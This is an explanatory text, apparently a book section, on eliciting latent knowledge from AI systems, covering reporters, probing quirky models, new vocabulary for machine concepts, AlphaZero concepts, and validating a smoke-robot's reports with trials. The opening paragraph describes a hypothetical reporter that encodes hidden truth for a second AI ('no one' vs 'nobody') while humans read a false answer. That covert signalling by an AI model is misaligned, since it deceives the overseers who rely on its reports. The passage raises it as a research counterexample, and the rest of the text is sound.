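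Another proposal is to reward the reporter when its answers help a second AI system do its own task. If the second system has no radar, it would benefit from learning about the person in the smoke. But the reporter could pass on this information in code, perhaps by writing "no one" when there is a person and "nobody" when there isn't. The second system could learn the code, but people would still read the same false answer.

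These counterexamples are deliberately pessimistic. The researchers wanted a method that would work in every case they could imagine, so a counterexample shows that a remedy could fail, not that it usually does. Some evidence from language models is encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to give systematically wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. Probes on the models' internal states could still largely recover the right answers, even for questions harder than those used to train the probes. But the team had created the errors and knew the correct answers, which people don't know in the difficult cases.

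### Concepts that have no human word

A reporter that honestly translates the robot's state still has to use words people know. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines divide up the world differently, and that we need new words for the machines' concepts. A familiar word encourages people to assume that the machine's concept matches theirs. An example is "roof rail" for the edge of the rubbish container that a lidar detector labelled a car.

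The researchers demonstrated the idea with a language model, not a robot. They added new words to its vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers that represents each word. One new word stood for a length requirement, and using it in a request controlled how long the response was. Another stood for the model's own standard of a good response, which helped the researchers see what that standard favoured.

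They consider the objection that existing words are enough, because a long description can express any new concept. They reply that nobody could talk easily about houses if they had to define a house every time. This is a good argument that new words are convenient. But an accident investigator who needs to understand a concept only once might prefer the long description, because they would still have to learn what a new word means.

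People might learn a machine's concepts from examples, as in a study of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero's network that human players lacked. The network represents each position as a list of numbers, h. They represented a concept as a direction v, a list of weights with as few large entries as possible, chosen so that v · h was higher for positions on the path AlphaZero preferred than for those on paths it rejected.

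The researchers kept only directions with information that was missing from the network's representations of human games, and only concepts that a second network could learn from examples. They then turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles. In one position, most players would capture with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions in some form of chess, tried to solve such puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new puzzles. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often the second time, without anyone having to name the concepts, and their comments suggested that they understood its plans.

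Four people are too few to establish this firmly. If each had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved by chance one time in 16 (6.25%), so a test based only on how many improved could not have reached the usual 5% threshold. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate learning a concept from getting used to this kind of puzzle or realizing that the surprising move is often right. And because the researchers had selected concepts that another network could learn, the study can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

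Chess is also an easier case than robot perception because the grandmasters could see the whole board. They had the same information about the position as AlphaZero, whereas a plot of radar echoes may leave out the property that a network's examples share.

### When a description is evidence

Researchers can check what the robot in the smoke reports by filling a hall with smoke and having a person stand behind the smoke in some trials and not in others, without letting the camera record anyone walking in. They then know whether someone is there without relying on the robot or on anyone's reading of its video.

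Suppose the reporter answers "yes" in 90 of 100 trials with a person and in 3 of 100 without. A human simulator that relied on the video could not have done this, since the video shows the same smoke in both cases. The result shows that the robot's state contains radar information about the person and that the reporter's answers reflect it. To check whether the reporter answers "yes" to any strong echo, researchers could replace the person with a metal locker.

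These trials also show how far to trust a later report. A "yes" is 30 times as likely when there is a person in the smoke as when there isn't. If only one smoky corridor in 51 has a person in it, a "yes" raises the odds that someone is there from 1:50 to 30:50, a probability of 37.5%. Most such reports would be false alarms, but the robot should still stop. The factor of 30 applies only to smoke, distances and people like those in the trials.

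If the robot stops and generates the sentence "I stopped because there is a person ahead", the trials support the claim that a person is ahead. To check whether the person caused the stop, researchers would have to repeat the run without the person but with the same smoke, and see whether the robot drives on.
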